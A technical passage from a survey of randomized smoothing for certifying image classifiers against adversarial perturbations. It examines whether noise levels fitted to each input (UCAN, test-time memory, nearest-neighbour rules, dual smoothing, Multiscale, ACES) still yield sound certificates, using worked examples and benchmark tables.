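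The class predicted at large σ may also be wrong. For example, the correct class at the origin of the plane is 1. If the search starts at σ = 1, about 61% of the noisy copies fall outside the disc, so the predicted class is 0, with a certified radius of 0.27. Raising σ to 10 increases the share outside to 99.5% and the radius to about 26. The search therefore moves towards ever larger certificates for the wrong class. Starting with σ below about 0.85 would have led to the correct class.

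Keeping the class predicted at σ₀ would not help here, because that class is already wrong. The search also cannot use the true label, which is available only for the final evaluation. Such an input already counts as a failure in the benchmark scores, but a user has no label to check against and may trust the answer because of its large radius.

Súkeník and colleagues also criticise the use of a single noisy copy per update, which makes the gradient extremely variable. An experiment by Alfarra and colleagues shows how much noisy estimates can worsen the choice of σ. They replaced gradient ascent with a grid of noise levels between 0 and 1, and kept the total at 200 network evaluations per image. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 10 noisy copies per level, with fewer levels when they used more copies. More copies gave better results, but even the best version did much worse than a constant σ. A likely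 reason is that the level with the highest estimate often came out highest only by chance.

The clamp makes the search systematically underestimate the radius when all the noisy copies agree. The search computes 2.05σ, while certification returns 3.81σ. Suppose all the copies agree at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 the top class has a probability of 0.9 with a single rival. Certification would give radii of about 0.95 and 0.64, so the lower noise level is better. The search computes 0.51 and 0.64, which makes the higher one look better.

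None of these problems invalidates the radius for a classifier that keeps the chosen σ, because the final certification draws fresh samples. But an unstable search makes σ more likely to change with the input. At the origin, for example, when σ is near 0.85, different random draws could lead the search to different classes even if the input is unperturbed.

### Fixing the noise for each certificate

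Hong and colleagues criticize earlier methods for letting the noise distribution change with the perturbation. The certificate for their method, UCAN, holds the distribution constant. When UCAN fits the noise to each image, one small network computes a shift μ(x) for the mean of the noise, and a second computes the noise levels σ(x) from the shifted image.

Their theorem concerns noisy copies of the form x + σ(x)ε + μ(x), with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The proof moves the scaling and the shift out of the noise and into the classifier. This gives a new base classifier f′, which first transforms its input using σ(x) and μ(x) and then applies f. Since f′ receives ordinary noise of equal width in every pixel, the standard theorem applies and gives a radius R. Converting back to the original pixels, the prediction is constant for every δ with

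‖δ/σ(x)‖ ≤ R,

where the division is also pixel by pixel. As printed, the transformation in the proof scales the image x along with the noise, which doesn't match the theorem. Applying the scaling only to differences from x corrects this, and the result is then sound for constant σ(x) and μ(x).

Hong and colleagues also defend making the noise depend on x by pointing out that every smoothing radius already depends on the clean input. They say the result is a region around x that "conceptually ensures robustness" and does not require actually adding noise to perturbed inputs.

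This defence has some merit, because the smoothing theorem still holds if someone looks at the clean input before choosing the noise. But if the system never has the clean image, the attacker can influence the noise settings as well as the image.

This version of UCAN therefore fails the recomputation test. The base classifier f′ in the proof contains σ(x) and μ(x), so changing x to x + δ also changes f′. A generator that returned σ = 25 at (50, 0) and σ = 0.25 at the origin, with no shift, would satisfy every condition of the theorem and still produce the false certificate from the example in the plane. The final function in UCAN's networks limits how large the settings are, but not how quickly they change from one image to the next.

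The shift μ(x) is a further concern because a generator could recognise the class of the clean image and shift the image towards a typical member of that class. The classifier f would then give almost the same answer for every noisy copy, and the certified radius would be large. But the generator would have done the real classification, on a clean image and before the attack, and the certificate would not test whether an attacker could mislead the generator. We cannot tell from the theorem alone how close a trained generator comes to this limiting case, but training does reward shifts that make f more accurate under noise.

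Hong and colleagues rate the version that fits the noise to each image as the best of their three at optimising the noise, but it is the only one that fails the recomputation test.

To pass, that version would need a proven limit on how much its settings can change between nearby images. The calculation is simple if σ is the same for all inputs and pixels and only the shift μ varies. If μ can change by at most L times the distance between two images, a perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise cloud by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖. The answer is then constant for every δ shorter than R/(1 + L), where R is the ordinary certified radius, so L = 1 would halve the radius. Changes in σ are harder to allow for because the cloud's width then changes as well as its position.

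## Storing certified test inputs to remove contradictions

A system that fits σ to each input can certify one class throughout a region and then return another class at a point inside it. One way to prevent this is to store what the system has certified and make later predictions agree with the store. *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) stores regions that each have a constant noise level, while Alfarra and colleagues store regions that each have a constant class. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes both as "test-time memorization", but the certificate depends much less on the network when the system stores a class than when it stores a noise level.

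### Storing a noise level

Wang and colleagues divide the input space into balls, called robust regions, and give each region its own σ. As Súkeník and colleagues explain, every certified ball must lie inside a single robust region. All the points a certificate covers then use the same σ, as the smoothing theorem requires.

Suppose a robust region has radius 1 and σ = 0.5, and a new image arrives at a distance of 0.4 from its centre. If the top class wins 99% of the noisy votes, the formula gives a radius of 1.16. But the edge of the region is only 0.6 away, and σ may differ beyond it, so the certified radius is 0.6.

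The system creates these regions while it processes the test images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* points out that this rules out parallel inference, because the σ for one image can depend on earlier images. Súkeník and colleagues add that both training and certification seem to require a lot of computation.

### Storing a class

Alfarra and colleagues use a memory in which each entry consists of an image, its predicted class and its certified ball. Stored balls with different classes must never overlap.

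When a new image arrives, the system fits σ to it and certifies it in the usual way, which gives a class and a radius r. It then compares the new ball with every stored one. Let R be the radius of a stored ball and d the distance between the two centres. If the balls overlap, there are three possibilities:

1. Both images have the same class. The system stores the new image and its ball unchanged.
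2. The classes differ, and the new image lies inside the stored ball. The new image takes the stored class, and its ball shrinks until it fits inside the stored one. Its radius becomes R − d, or stays at r if r is smaller.
3. The classes differ, and the new image lies outside the stored ball. The new image keeps its class, but its radius shrinks to d − R, so that the balls only touch.

Once a ball is in the memory, every later input inside it gets the stored class. Alfarra and colleagues therefore call the certificate sound "by construction", which is true for inputs that arrive after the ball is stored.

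This argument doesn't use the smoothing theorem. Even if an unlucky noise sample produced a radius that was too large, the memory would still enforce that radius on later inputs, so the failure probability α doesn't affect the guarantee.

For an image inside a stored ball of another class, the published code returns a radius of R − d, even when r is smaller. With R = 1, d = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the written algorithm gives a radius of 0.3 and the code gives 0.9. Both radii are valid because the whole stored ball already has the stored class.

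In Wang and colleagues' system, by contrast, the smoothed classifier still chooses the class. An arbitrary robust region could force an unsuitable σ on later images, but it could not make an answer constant unless the noisy votes supported that answer.

### How the order of arrival changes the result

Suppose a classifier assigns class A to the test point 0 on a line and class B to the test point 1.5, each with a radius of 1 before the system checks the memory. The balls overlap, but neither contains the other's centre, so the point that arrives second keeps its class and its radius shrinks to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Suppose also that only the prediction A is correct.

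| Order | Radius at 0 | Radius at 1.5 | Certified accuracy at r = 0.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 first | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 first | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.25 |

The network, noise and test set are the same in both rows. Changing only the order halves the ACR and reduces certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 50% to zero.

If the points are closer together, their order can also change the predicted classes. For example, the second point could be at 0.8 instead of 1.5, with both points truly in class A. If 0 arrives first, the point at 0.8 lies inside its ball and gets class A, so both answers are correct. If 0.8 arrives first, both points get class B and both answers are wrong.

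Súkeník and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by manipulating the order of the inputs. In the example, an attacker who wants the system to misclassify 0 only needs to submit 0.8 first. Such an attack combines evasion with poisoning because the system builds its memory from test inputs, so a harmful input can corrupt the answers to later inputs as well as its own.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their results could depend on the order of the test inputs, but say it made no difference in their experiments because no two balls with different classes overlapped. Súkeník and colleagues think a fair comparison should use the order that gives the worst certified accuracy.

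### When the perturbed input arrives first

The memory protects a clean input only after the system has certified it. Suppose the clean image is 0, and an attacker changes it to 0.8 before the system receives it. The system returns class B, and nothing in the memory contradicts this answer. Certifying 0 would have given class A with a radius of 1, which covers 0.8, but the system never received 0 and so never stored that ball.

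If the clean image arrives later, it lies inside the ball around 0.8, so it also gets class B. This happens only because the system stored the wrong answer caused by the attack and now applies it to the clean image. With a constant σ and no memory, a certificate at a perturbed image shows that the same fixed classifier would give the clean original the same class.

Certified accuracy in a benchmark does not reflect this problem, because every test image arrives clean. In use, the method needs clean inputs first, as in the library with its closed archive. With the memory, the library can identify a tampered letter without a catalogue number by finding the stored ball that contains it. The library then takes the class from the record of the original, much as it would if it looked up the catalogue number.

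### Storage, sessions and devices

The memory grows with every input and, according to Alfarra and colleagues, takes order N storage for N inputs. For an input outside all stored balls, the method makes N comparisons to establish that it is outside, certifies it as usual, and makes up to N more comparisons to adjust its radius. This overhead is small for a benchmark, and the 1.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image that Alfarra and colleagues report already includes it.

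Storing certified inputs would take far more memory and computation in a system that runs continuously. Súkeník and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example. A camera that records 30 colour frames per second at 224 × 224 pixels produces 108,000 frames, or about 16 gigabytes, in one hour. By the end of that hour, the system would have to compare each new frame with up to 108,000 stored ones.

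Discarding old entries would save space but also cancel their guarantees. The guarantees are also lost when a system restarts, as in Súkeník and colleagues' security camera example.

Separate devices, such as the unsynchronised phones described earlier, can also contradict each other. In the example on the line, this happens if one phone receives 0 first and another receives 0.8 first. To prevent this, the phones would have to share every certified input before any of them answered the next one.

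### A constant radius for every image

Súkeník and colleagues raise an objection they consider more serious than those about order or storage. They argue that once the memory provides the guarantee, the smoothing formula is only one of many ways to choose a radius, and a much simpler one would score far better.

One method, proposed as a thought experiment, classifies each test image with the base classifier f, or with a smoothed classifier that uses a very small constant σ. It then surrounds every image with a ball of the same radius, chosen from the size of the test set and the typical distance between neighbouring images so that the balls do not overlap. The method stores each ball with its image's predicted class and gives that class to any later input that falls inside the ball. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a radius of 4 or 5 is claimed to be "completely safe".

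The certificates would be sound in the same sense as those of Alfarra and colleagues. Without clashes, the certified accuracy at radius 4 would equal the ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.12 classifies 83% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its certified accuracy would be 83% at every radius up to 4, and its ACR would be about 3.3. By comparison, in the results given earlier, Alfarra and colleagues' network with fitted noise had an ACR of 0.784 and a certified accuracy of 0.5% at radius 2.5.

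Súkeník and colleagues describe this method, without recommending it, to show that a high certified accuracy means little if a method can obtain it without measuring anything about the network. An ordinary network that fails under tiny perturbations would score even higher than a robust one, because it is usually more accurate on clean images.

Alfarra and colleagues discuss arbitrary radii in their appendix and reject them as suboptimal. If every ball is large, many later inputs will fall inside balls of another class, which changes their predictions or reduces their radii. Making every ball small keeps accuracy high, but the certificates cover little. They argue that fitted noise better balances accuracy and coverage.

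The strength of this reply depends on how far apart the test images are. It would be a good reply if the system received many inputs close together. But on a benchmark where balls almost never meet, large radii have almost no downside, so the arbitrary choice scores well.

### How far apart the images are

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that a perturbation can be judged small only relative to the data, so they measured distances between images of different classes. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with duplicates removed and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the closest two images with different labels were 3.61 apart in ℓ2 distance.

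Two balls of equal radius overlap if the radius is more than half the distance between their centres, which is about 1.8 for two images 3.61 apart. At radius 4, each image lies inside the other's ball. If the network classified both correctly, the one that arrived second would still be assigned the wrong class, with a radius of 4 − 3.61 = 0.39. A radius of 4 or 5 is therefore not completely safe if the test set contains a pair this close.

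*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) represents such overlaps as a conflict graph. Every labelled data point is a vertex, and an edge joins two points of different classes if their neighbourhoods intersect. No classifier can be correct throughout the neighbourhoods of two joined points, because it would have to return two classes where they intersect. If the graph has no edges, a classifier can be correct throughout every neighbourhood by storing a list of labelled balls.

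Súkeník and colleagues probably chose 4 or 5 because it is about half the distance between typical neighbours. The settings they used for their distance-based noise formula support this reading, since they imply that a CIFAR-10 test image is, on average, roughly 10 away from its 20 nearest training images. But whether a clash occurs depends on the closest pairs, which can be much closer than the average.

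The thought experiment still works with a smaller radius of 1.8, at which balls around images with different true labels would not overlap in the set that Risse and colleagues measured. The σ = 0.12 classifier would then have a certified accuracy of up to 83% at radius 1.75, while fitted noise achieved 3.2% on networks trained by the same method. Its ACR would be up to about 1.5, almost twice the 0.784 from fitted noise. A few clashes might remain where the network misclassifies an image that is close to another of the same true class, but they would have to be very common to remove this advantage.

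The safe radius depends on the dataset. *OCCAM* (2024) counted identical images with different labels and found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet. The smallest distance between differently labelled images is therefore zero in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Identical images would not cause a contradiction in the memory, because the published code returns the stored class for an image it has already seen, and one of the two predictions counts as an error.

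### Whether larger test sets would cause clashes

Súkeník and colleagues expect clashes in larger test sets. They state that the average distance to the closest neighbour falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. This would be a rapid decline, since a hundred times as many images would reduce the average distance tenfold.

In high dimensions, however, the distance to the closest neighbour usually shrinks much more slowly as points are added. If n points are spread evenly through a region with k dimensions, the number within a distance r of any one of them is proportional to n·rᵏ. The closest neighbour is at about the distance where this number reaches one, which is proportional to n^(−1/k). This matches the 1/√n rate only if k = 2.

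A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but real images vary in far fewer independent ways, so the effective k is much smaller. If k were 25, for example, having a hundred times as many images would reduce the distance to the closest neighbour by about 17%, compared with 90% if the distance fell as 1/√n. The distance between the closest pair in the whole set falls faster, as n^(−2/k), but would still shrink by only about 31%.

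So collecting more independent photographs would probably produce clashes much more slowly than Súkeník and colleagues suggest. But the inputs to a deployed system are not independent. Consecutive video frames can be almost identical and still get different predicted classes, and an attacker can submit inputs at whatever distance causes a clash.

Súkeník and colleagues also reject the idea that high dimension by itself prevents clashes. Distances between images grow with the number of pixels, but σ must grow too for the certified radii to remain useful. For example, quadrupling the number of pixels in the same pictures roughly doubles both the distances and the σ needed. The radii stay about as large relative to the distances, so the number of images needed to cause a clash hardly changes. This argument is sound for changes in resolution and does not depend on the 1/√n rate.

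### Why the benchmark images did not clash

Alfarra and colleagues report that they never found overlapping balls with different predicted classes on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They offer three explanations: images are far apart in high dimensions compared with the radii that smoothing can certify, the classifier tends to give nearby images the same class, and the fitted σ stays at or below 1, which limits the radius to about 4.

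The limit of 4 would not prevent clashes by itself, because two balls of radius 4 overlap whenever their centres are less than 8 apart. But most of the radii on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. Two correctly classified images at the measured minimum distance of 3.61 can clash only if at least one has a radius above 1.8. In Alfarra and colleagues' ℓ2 experiments, no network with fitted noise classified more than 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a radius of 1.75 or more.

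*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also provides some evidence that close images tend to share a class. It compared the distances between classes under the original labels and under randomly assigned ones. Random labels considerably reduced the separation between classes in CIFAR-10 and other datasets. A reasonably accurate classifier will therefore often give close images the same answer. The experiment measured distance as the largest change in any pixel, so it supports the explanation only indirectly for ℓ2 balls.

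These explanations for the absence of clashes also show why that absence is weak evidence for the certificates. A certificate covers every point in a ball, but a search for clashes compares only the test images. If the balls are small and the images are far apart, almost every ball contains no test image except its own centre, so the search tests almost none of the perturbed inputs that the certificate is meant to cover.

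In the smaller version of the counterexample in the plane, suppose the test set includes (0.5, 0) and no other point nearby. The memory then records no clash, even though the certificate at (0.5, 0) is false for the system without a memory.

Because there were no clashes, the memory never changed a prediction or a radius in these experiments, so the accuracy figures would have been the same without it. Alfarra and colleagues say that every reported radius was the one ordinary certification had given, and they use the same name for the classifier with and without the memory.

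Running the recomputation test with an empty memory would be more informative, because no stored ball could then hide a change of class.

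## Varying the noise by a rule fixed in advance

Developers can vary the noise level across inputs without a memory or a search at test time by fixing a rule σ(x), along with the base classifier f, before any test input arrives. The resulting certificates are inductive, but a valid one must either account for any change in σ between x and x + δ or prove that σ stays the same throughout the certified region.

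### The worst case when σ changes

The proof by Cohen and colleagues compares two noise distributions of equal width. The base classifier whose top-class probability falls the most from one to the other has a flat boundary. Súkeník and colleagues make the same comparison for distributions of different widths, with noise level σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ. Among all base classifiers that give the top class probability p under the noise around x, the worst one assigns the rival class to the points where the second distribution is densest relative to the first.

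If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, those points form a ball. Its centre is

x + δ · σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²),

which lies on the line from x through x + δ, beyond x + δ. If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, the rival class gets everything outside a ball whose centre is on the opposite side of x. With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.49, the centre is about 25 times as far from x as x + δ is. As the two noise levels approach each other, the centre moves off to infinity and the surface of the ball flattens, until at σ₁ = σ₀ it becomes the flat boundary of the original proof.

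The share of each cloud inside the ball has no simple formula, but software can compute it from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared distance between a Gaussian point and a fixed centre.

### The dimension limit

When an input has many dimensions, a small change in σ produces an almost completely different set of noisy copies. The length of Gaussian noise in N dimensions is close to σ√N, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, however large N is. A CIFAR-10 image has N = 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.5 nearly all the noisy copies lie about 27.7 from the image, with a standard deviation of 0.35. At σ = 0.475 they lie about 26.3 away, so the two sets of copies form thin shells that barely overlap.

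Suppose f assigns the rival class to a ball around x with a radius just over 26.6. This ball contains 0.1% of the noisy copies of x at σ = 0.5, so the top class has p = 0.999. At σ = 0.475 it contains about 80% of the copies, so the rival class wins. Lowering σ by 5% has changed the prediction for the same image. In two dimensions the same change in σ would not change the prediction, because a ball containing 0.1% of the copies at σ = 0.5 would contain only 0.11% at σ = 0.475.

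Súkeník and colleagues use this effect to derive a limit on any proof that uses only p. Their table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ at which such a proof can cover the second point. Below that ratio, no such proof can, however close the point is to x.

| Images | Values per image | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
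| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The last column is the most favourable case in practice, because 0.99993 is the highest lower bound that 100,000 samples can give at α = 0.001.

A CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.55 if σ is constant. If σ varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires σ to be at least 0.953 × 0.5, or about 0.477, at every point within that distance. The actual minimum is higher because the table describes points right next to x, whereas at a distance of 1 the center of the noise has also moved, which reduces the margin.

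Larger images are farther apart, which leaves σ more room to change, but they also need a larger σ, which tightens the limit. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that, with both effects included, the possible relative difference in σ between two typical test images still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

A real network is unlikely to have a ball-shaped decision region around each image, but we can't rule this out from p alone, so a certificate based on p must also hold in that case.

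### A noise level based on nearest neighbours

Súkeník and colleagues stay within the limit by controlling how fast their nearest-neighbour noise level can change:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r(d(x) − m)).

Here d(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, σ_b is the base noise level, and m is a constant (5 for CIFAR-10). The reasoning is that an image far from all others is probably also far from a decision boundary and can tolerate more noise, while dense clusters of training images tend to lie close to a boundary.

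Moving x by a distance a changes d(x) by at most a, because of the triangle inequality. The logarithm of σ therefore changes by at most ra, so σ stays between σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra). Súkeník and colleagues prove that these two extremes are the worst cases, so the certification procedure tests only these two values at each distance from x. It stops at the first distance where the worst-case classifier would give the rival class half the votes.

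The resulting radius is never larger than the one a constant σ₀ would give at the same input with the same p. Any gain has to come from a better choice of σ₀. A normal approximation that is not in the paper shows how much radius the varying σ costs:

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1 + 2Nr²σ₀²).

The numerator is the ordinary radius. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the radius shrinks by about 0.4% at σ₀ = 0.12, 7% at σ₀ = 0.5 and 21% at σ₀ = 1. On ImageNet, the same r would shrink the radius by 70% at σ₀ = 0.5.

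With r = 0.01, an image whose average distance is 15 gets a σ only about 10% higher than one whose average distance is 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart, so the largest possible σ under the rule is about 1.74 times the smallest. By comparison, researchers commonly try constant noise levels from 0.12 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

The results on CIFAR-10 are modest. The rule gave better certified accuracy than a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but was generally worse at 0.5. This matches the approximation, in which the loss grows with σ₀. The clearest improvement was at large radii, where certified accuracy no longer fell to zero at a single maximum radius.

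Varying the noise hardly changed accuracy on clean images. Averaged over eight runs with r = 0.01, accuracy was 85.2% with varying noise and 85.1% with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 78.0% and 79.2% at σ = 0.25, and 67.3% and 67.4% at σ = 0.5. Súkeník and colleagues consider none of these differences significant.

Súkeník and colleagues also hoped to reduce the differences in accuracy between classes. Heavy noise shrinks decision regions that other classes surround, so some classes lose much more accuracy than others. They cite earlier measurements on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1. A rule that gave the vulnerable images less noise could in principle protect them, but the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes was nearly the same with both methods. It was 0.076 for each at σ = 0.12, and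 0.120 against 0.122 at σ = 0.5.

One possible explanation is that the rule chooses the wrong images for extra noise. Another is that it cannot change σ enough. Súkeník and colleagues find some support for both. They suspect that distances in pixel space poorly reflect differences in content, which would make d(x) a poor guide to the decision boundary. On artificial data designed to suit the rule, it raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.3% in 6 dimensions and from 83% to 85% in 60. In 400 dimensions, r had to be as low as 0.005, and accuracy was the same as with a constant σ. The method has not been applied to ImageNet, where the chi-squared calculations become numerically unstable.

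### Keeping σ constant inside the certified region

A rule can change σ by large amounts if it does so in jumps and keeps σ constant between them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, published in December 2025, states the condition as a theorem. Suppose σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of the input x, and the ordinary smoothing formula with that σ gives a radius R_c. Then the prediction is the same for every perturbation shorter than

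min(R_σ, R_c).

This does not contradict the dimension limit. Within R_σ, the classifier with varying noise is identical to one with a constant σ, so the two noise clouds have the same width and the worst-case boundary is flat again. Súkeník and colleagues note that this happens whenever two points have equal noise levels, even if the noise varies elsewhere. The limit still applies where σ jumps. Between regions with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the ratio is far below 0.953, so no certificate based on p alone can cross the border. Under the theorem, the certified region therefore ends at the border, so images close to a border get small radii.

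The greater freedom in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* comes more from its extra assumption, that σ is constant in the region, than from its proof. The paper attributes it to a different style of proof, which uses a limit on how fast σΦ⁻¹(p) can change as the input moves, but the original Neyman–Pearson argument also works once σ is constant there.

The theorem leaves open how a developer can prove that σ is constant around x. Memory-based certification did this by storing regions at test time. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* instead treats the choice of σ as a second classification problem. A separate network, the noise estimator, assigns each image to one of a few noise levels, which on CIFAR-10 are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Smoothing this network with a constant noise level σ_e gives it a certified radius of its own, and within that radius the chosen σ cannot change. Certification has three steps:

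1. Add noise of level σ_e = 1 to many copies of x and let the noise estimator vote on them. Certify the winning noise level σ with failure probability α/2. This gives R_σ.
2. Add noise of level σ to new copies of x and let the classifier vote on them. Certify the winning class with failure probability α/2. This gives R_c.
3. Return the class and the smaller of the two radii.

For example, suppose 90% of the estimator's votes are for σ = 0.5, and the classifier then gives the top class 99% of the votes at that level. Ignoring sampling error, R_σ is 1.28 and R_c is 1.16, so the certified radius is 1.16. If only 70% of the estimator's votes were for σ = 0.5, R_σ and the certified radius would both be 0.52, even with the same classifier votes.

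The chance that at least one of the two certificates is wrong is at most α/2 + α/2 = α, even if both use the same noise samples, because this bound does not require the errors to be independent. Using α/2 instead of α for each certificate reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples at σ = 1, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 when the top class gets 99% of the votes, and from 0.2409 to 0.2401 when it gets 60%.

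The method passes the recomputation test. If x + δ arrives instead of x, the system runs both steps again. The estimator outputs the same σ because δ is shorter than R_σ, and the classifier then returns the same class because δ is also shorter than R_c. The developers trained both networks before any test input arrived, so the certificate has the form of guarantee (1).

### Training the noise estimator

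To train the estimator, the developers estimate each training image's certified radius at every candidate noise level, using only 100 noisy copies per level. They do not simply label each image with its best level, because a wrong choice reduces the radius more for some images than for others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives the example of one image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, and another with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wrong choice reduces the first image's radius to 0 but the second's by only a quarter.

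The training target therefore gives each level a weight proportional to the exponential of its radius. The middle level gets a weight of 0.71 for the first image but only 0.36 for the second, so training does little to make the estimator distinguish sharply between the levels for the second image. This weighting made the estimator choose the best level less often, but it also made large losses of radius rarer. Another term in the training objective encourages the same output under different noise, which increases R_σ. After training the estimator, the developers fine-tune the classifier at the noise levels the estimator chooses.

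Adding noise levels can reduce certified accuracy. With an off-the-shelf classifier on CIFAR-10, the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave a certified accuracy of 41.3% at radius 0.5. Adding 0.75 reduced this to 35.0%. One likely reason is that every additional level creates new borders, and R_σ cannot exceed the distance to the nearest one. The estimator also has to distinguish more similar options, and must do so under noise of level 1, even for images that the classifier will receive with much less noise. Using only 0.25 and 0.5 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 48.4%, but no image then had a radius of 1.75 or more.

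Preparing the training labels takes a lot of computation for large images. It took 6 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, but about 42 hours on 128 cards for ImageNet.

### The comparison with Multiscale

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* compares its method mainly with Multiscale, which Jeong and Shin proposed in *Multi-Scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2024). Multiscale tries the noise levels from largest to smallest instead of using a noise estimator. It stops at the first level where the smoothed classifier can certify a class and draws no samples at the remaining levels.

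For the answer to stay the same at x + δ, the cascade must stop at the same noise level there. The class it returned must keep its majority at that level, and no class may gain a majority at any of the larger levels, where none had one at x. Smoothing can guarantee both because it limits how fast each class's share of the votes can rise or fall. In effect, Multiscale also certifies that σ is constant near x. Suppose the top class at σ = 1 gets 40% of the votes, so the cascade moves on to σ = 0.5, where the top class gets 90%. The votes at σ = 0.5 alone would give a radius of 0.64, but a perturbation of length 0.25 might lift the 40% at σ = 1 to one half, so the certified radius is only about 0.25.

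Multiscale's weakness is that the largest σ that works often does not give the largest radius. In the earlier example with radii of 0.58, 0.82 and 0.52 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, it would stop at σ = 1 and return 0.52, the smallest of the three.

Both methods use denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy before an image network classifies it. Certification used 10,000 noisy copies and a total failure probability of 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

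| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale | 76.51% | 54.78% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 5.31% | 2.34% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.53% | 57.48% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% | 3.14% |

Dual smoothing is better at every radius in the table except zero, where it scores six percentage points lower. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 15.6% at radius 0.5, which is a relative gain; the absolute difference is 6.1 percentage points. A constant σ of 0.25 scores higher than both methods at that radius but certifies nothing at radius 1.

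On ImageNet, the methods chose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing gains seven points at radius 1 but loses eight at radius 2. The sampling ceiling probably explains much of the loss at radius 2. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.0005, no image can have a radius above about 3.17σ, which is 1.59 at σ = 0.5, so only images that get σ = 1 can reach radius 2. Multiscale assigns σ = 1 to as many images as possible, because it accepts that level whenever it works. The noise estimator assigns some of these images σ = 0.5, and for others R_σ may be too small.

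Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds on average with dual smoothing, 20.21 seconds with Multiscale and 14.07 seconds with a constant σ. Dual smoothing therefore takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing. Its time is the same for every image, while Multiscale takes 14 seconds for an image it certifies at the first level and 42 seconds for one that needs all three levels.

### Switching between networks

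The theorem for locally constant noise still holds if a developer uses a different network as the base classifier for each σ. R_σ then also guarantees that a perturbation cannot switch the image to another network. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) had already used this idea in a more extreme form. Its system, ACES, chooses between a smoothed network, which gives certificates, and an ordinary network, which receives the image without noise and is much more accurate but gives no certificates.

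The choice depends on how confident the smoothed network is. For each noisy copy, the selector measures the entropy of the network's output, which is low when one class dominates, and votes for the smoothed network if the entropy is below a threshold. If the smoothed network wins the vote, the certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the network's own, with α/2 for each, as in the later dual method. If the ordinary network wins, the radius is zero. An attacker who stays within the certified radius therefore cannot switch an image to the ordinary network.

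On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the smoothed network alone classified 57.2% of clean images correctly, and 42.2% had a correct certificate at radius 1. The ordinary network alone classified 83.4% correctly but provided no certificates. With a low threshold, ACES classified 80.0% of clean images correctly, and 28.2% had a correct certificate at radius 1. A developer can change the threshold without retraining, and so choose any compromise between the two extremes. These figures come from 500 test images, so each has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

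ACES does not make the accurate network more robust. At the low threshold, more than half the images go to that network, and a tiny perturbation may change the answer for any of them. The method is useful when a system needs good accuracy on all inputs but can benefit from a guarantee on some of them.

### Accounting for what the noise reveals

The methods above set the noise level deterministically before the classifier votes. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues let the second stage depend on the random outcome of the first. They use differential privacy, a framework for bounding how much the output of a randomised computation can reveal about a small change in its input. Its composition rules combine the bounds for successive steps, even when each step depends on earlier results.

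In the first step, the system adds noise to the image, and a network uses the noisy image to compute a mask that marks the important pixels. In the second step, it applies the mask to the original image, adds fresh noise and classifies the result. The mask depends on the image, but only through a noisy copy whose influence the accounting already includes. If both steps used the whole image with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, together they would protect it as well as a single step with a level σ given by

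1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

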